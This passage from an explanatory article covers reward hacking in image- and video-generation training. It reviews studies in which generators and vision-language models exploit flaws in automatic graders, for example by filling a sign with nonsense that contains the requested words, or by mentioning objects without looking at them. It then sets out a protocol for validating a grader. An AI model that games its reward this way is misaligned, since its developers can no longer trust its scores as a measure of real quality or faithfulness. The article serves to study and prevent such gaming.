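Newer answering models are usually better, but overall accuracy can hide the mistakes that training exploits. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, then tested several models. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 99% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 49% of those whose answer was "no". Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 81% to 85% of the "no" questions. Soft-TIFA uses a smaller model related to Qwen3-VL-32B to answer its questions, though they are simpler than the ones in this test.

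A new grader can still have flaws that a generator will learn to exploit during training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* retrains the grader as the generator learns. The grader learns to tell generated images from high-quality reference images, while the generator learns to raise the grader's score. If the generator starts to exploit a flaw, the grader learns to recognize the resulting images as generated and score them lower.

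In the earlier comparisons, people preferred the resulting images for quality and aesthetics. But this kind of retraining teaches the grader what good images look like, and it needs good images to compare with. One version gets its faithfulness reward from a fixed score such as GenEval, and retraining doesn't correct that score's errors.

### Combining graders and adding tools

Using several graders makes gaming harder only if they make different mistakes. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Gemini 3 Flash picked the trained model's images over the original's only 38.2% of the time. All four scores were trained on human preferences, and Ban and colleagues conclude that combining them strengthened their shared bias towards aesthetics.

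People preferred images from a generator trained on PickScore combined with questions about the prompt. Across 1,899 votes, it won 70.2% of the time against the generator trained on the four-score combination, 56.2% against the one trained on PickScore alone and 55.9% against the original generator. The last two leads are small but probably real, though each pairing had only a few hundred votes. People chose the image they preferred overall, so the votes don't measure faithfulness separately.

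Some methods lower the score when the graders' scores differ. TextNorm does this for two of its three sets of prompts by subtracting the variance of the graders' scores from their average. If two graders give an image 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so subtracting the full variance gives 0.51. But if both graders miss the same flaw and each gives 0.9, the variance is zero and the score stays at 0.9.

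Graders based on the same model are likely to share such flaws, because they process the image in the same way. The method that raised FLUX.2-dev's rating has this weakness. Qwen3.6-27B answers the method's questions about the prompt, its questions about unrequested content and its detector questions, and the Arena preference model is a retrained copy of that model. But the researchers also measured the results with other models and with human votes.

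How the scores are added also matters. If one score ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 within a group of images and another only from 0.21 to 0.23, the first determines almost the whole sum. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each score within the group before adding them. The rescaled sum won only 51.3% of comparisons against a plain weighted sum. Rescaling also makes tiny differences count as much as large ones, which *Pref-GRPO* describes as a cause of some reward hacking.

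Tools that work differently from a vision-language model are more likely to make different mistakes. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It creates artificial scenes, derives prompts from them, and checks the generated pixels with ordinary programs, so there is no answering model to fool. As the title indicates, what the generator learned also helped with natural prompts. But such programs can't check everything people ask for, and probably couldn't check whether an image shows a dog chasing a cat.

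For lettering, the researchers who trained FLUX.2-dev also tested a two-step check on another generator, Ideogram 4. A vision-language model copies out all the text in the image without seeing the prompt, so the prompt can't suggest an answer. Software then compares the copy with the requested words:

$$0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of words found}$$

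An exact match only requires the requested words to appear somewhere in the copy, so a generator could cover a sign in nonsense that includes "no dogs" and still get at least 0.7. *GARDO* (2025) found that standard training on a text-reading reward raised the reward but lowered image quality. Cropping and enlarging parts of the image might also help a grader, but it didn't reliably help open models in Sun, Tu and colleagues' tests on altered pictures.

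### Evidence from models that answer questions

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a reward and a separate check in a related setting. They trained models to answer questions about images, or to refuse when answering would be unsafe. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each answer showed reward hacking.

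The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A second checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third also checked for words describing what was in the image. The table shows the share of answers that the judge classed as hacking, for models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

| Reward | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
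| Keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Those keywords plus words about the image | 27.7% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Adding a poor check of the image made results slightly worse at every model size, because a model could mention objects without looking at them. Averages also hid some of the damage. With the keyword reward, the largest model's answers improved on average, but 26.4% of them got worse.

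For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the visual evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra visual checks help only if they are reliable. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because the task was also different and the same model did the checking during training and measured the hacking afterwards.

A grader for generated video also needs a model that bases its answers on the video. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and tested it by shuffling the frames. Between about steps 16 and 24 of training, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling jumped from under 80% to about 91%. Penalizing correct answers that didn't change lowered the share to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, but the share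 stayed between 78% and 88% when the penalty started later.

Accuracy also fell under the penalty, from 82% to 61% in one run and 55% in a stricter one. Xu attributes most of this drop to the loss of lucky guesses, but the penalty may also have harmed real ability, since a single frame is enough to answer some questions. The study didn't grade generated videos, but shuffling the frames would be an easy way to test a grader that does. If a prompt asks for a dog to chase a cat and then lie down, changing the order of the frames should change the score.

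### How to validate a grader before relying on it

No single design meets all the requirements, so a developer has to find out how a particular grader behaves under optimization. A practical test could work like this:

1. Choose several hundred prompts that played no part in building the grader. Include relations, counts and negation, and some prompts that the generator rarely gets right.
2. Optimize against the grader at several strengths. For selection, keep the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 images. For training, save the generator at regular intervals, including well past the point where the images look best.
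3. At each strength, record the grader's score and how far the generator has moved from its original version.
4. Collect the highest-scoring images and a random sample from each strength. Mix them with images from the original generator and hide where each one came from.
5. Ask people whether each image shows everything in the prompt. They should not answer the grader's own questions, because those may share its gaps. Have them rate distortions separately.
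6. Score the same images with a second grader that uses a different model and, if possible, a different method.
7. Among the images whose score rose compared with the original generator's image for the same prompt, count how many people judged to be worse. Yao and colleagues used a similar measure to find failures that training had newly rewarded.

The results might look like this invented example:

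| Training steps | Grader's score | Second grader's score | Faithful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 56% |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 58% |
| 900 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 49% |

Someone who saw only the first score would train for 900 steps, although stopping at around 300 would be better according to the human ratings. The second grader's scores barely reflect the later decline in human ratings, so it probably shares some of the first grader's errors. *GARDO* defines reward hacking as ending up worse than the original generator. This run doesn't meet that definition because the generator is still better at 900 steps than at the start, even though it has lost two thirds of its best gain. It is therefore important to measure quality at intermediate steps as well.

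With 300 images at each strength, the human ratings have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. This is precise enough to detect the fall from 58% to 49% if the same prompts are used each time, but not to choose between 100 and 300 steps. The images that scored high but failed are the test's most useful results, because they show which questions or detectors to add. After adding them, the developer should repeat the test with new prompts, since the generator will then be training against a different grader.
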